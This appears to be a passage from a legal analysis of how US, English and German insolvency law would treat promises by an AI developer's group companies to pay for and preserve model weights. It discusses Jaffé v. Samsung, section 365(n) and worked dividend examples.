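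Jaffé had obtained recognition in the United States under chapter 15, the American version of UNCITRAL's first model law. The licensees relied on section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code. That section lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after an insolvent licensor rejects the licence, as long as the licensee pays any royalties it owes. Congress had added this protection in 1988, after an appeal court allowed a licensor to take a licence away. Jaffé replied that German law should govern the contracts of a German company.

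The US bankruptcy court decided the dispute under section 1522, which requires a court to ensure that creditors are sufficiently protected when it lets a foreign representative deal with assets in the United States. Jaffé's expert estimated that the estate would lose about $47 million if the licensees kept their American licences. Jaffé offered new licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. But the licensees had built their businesses around the patents, and a later owner might become insolvent or refuse to honour the new licences. The court therefore let them keep the old ones.

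The federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit affirmed this in December 2013, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Protects Patent Licensees from Termination of Licenses* (2013) reports. The court also worried that other licensors might move their patents to German companies set up only to escape their licences, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Glass half full for U.S. creditors in Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Co*.

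The licensees kept their rights under the American patents, but the ruling did not cover Qimonda's patents in other countries. It also does not guarantee future licensees the same protection, because US courts balance the interests in each case, as Smith, Harbour and Daily (2013) stress in *No Bright-Line For Foreign Insolvency Law In Ch. 15*. A concurring judge said that the appeal court had decided only whether the lower court used its discretion reasonably.

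A representative in the United States could use the same argument against a German developer's insolvency administrator. Section 365(n) covers trade secrets as well as patents and copyright, and a developer that keeps its weights confidential can probably treat them as a trade secret. That avoids some of the doubt about whether copyright protects weights. But the section would not require the estate to pay for storage.

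### A US parent with English and German subsidiaries

Suppose a Californian parent owns the models, an English subsidiary employs researchers, and a German subsidiary sells to customers. A promise by the parent does not bind the subsidiaries, even if they all use the same name. The contract should therefore identify which company makes each promise.

The parent would almost certainly use chapter 11, which lets a company, with the court's approval, reject an unfinished contract and leave the other party with an unsecured claim. It might also put the English subsidiary into chapter 11, because US courts accept foreign companies with only a little property in the United States. *Gibbs* would be most useful in that case, since an English subsidiary is likely to have assets in England.

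| Company that made the promise | Likely proceedings | How the company can drop it | What choosing English law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US parent | United States | rejection with the court's approval | a possible claim in full against the parent's English assets |
| English subsidiary | England | breach in administration or disclaimer in liquidation | very little |
| English subsidiary in the parent's US case | United States | rejection with the court's approval | a possible claim in full, with more assets within reach |
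| German subsidiary | Germany | refusal under section 103 | little, unless it has assets in England |

For the 10 million payment, the subsidiary's finances matter more than the governing law. Suppose the English subsidiary has 20 million left for unsecured creditors and owes 10 million to others. If it had also promised the payment, its unsecured debts would total 20 million and the representative would be paid in full, compared with 2 million from the parent. But lenders and computing suppliers often ask subsidiaries to guarantee the parent's debts. If the subsidiary had guaranteed 490 million of that debt, the dividend would fall to about 3.9 percent and the representative would get 392,000.

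The representative should ask both companies to promise the payment. It could then claim the full 10 million in each insolvency, provided it did not collect more than 10 million in total. The English subsidiary should get a real benefit in return, such as help from the model with its own safety research. Otherwise its liquidator might challenge the promise as a transaction at an undervalue.

For storage, it matters most which company holds the weights. An English subsidiary cannot keep a promise to preserve a model if the only copy is on the parent's servers. If the subsidiary has a copy on a disk it owns in London, the disk is not part of the parent's estate, and section 365(n) might let the subsidiary keep its licence even if the parent rejected it. The parent's creditors could still have the subsidiary's shares sold, but the subsidiary would remain bound by its promise.
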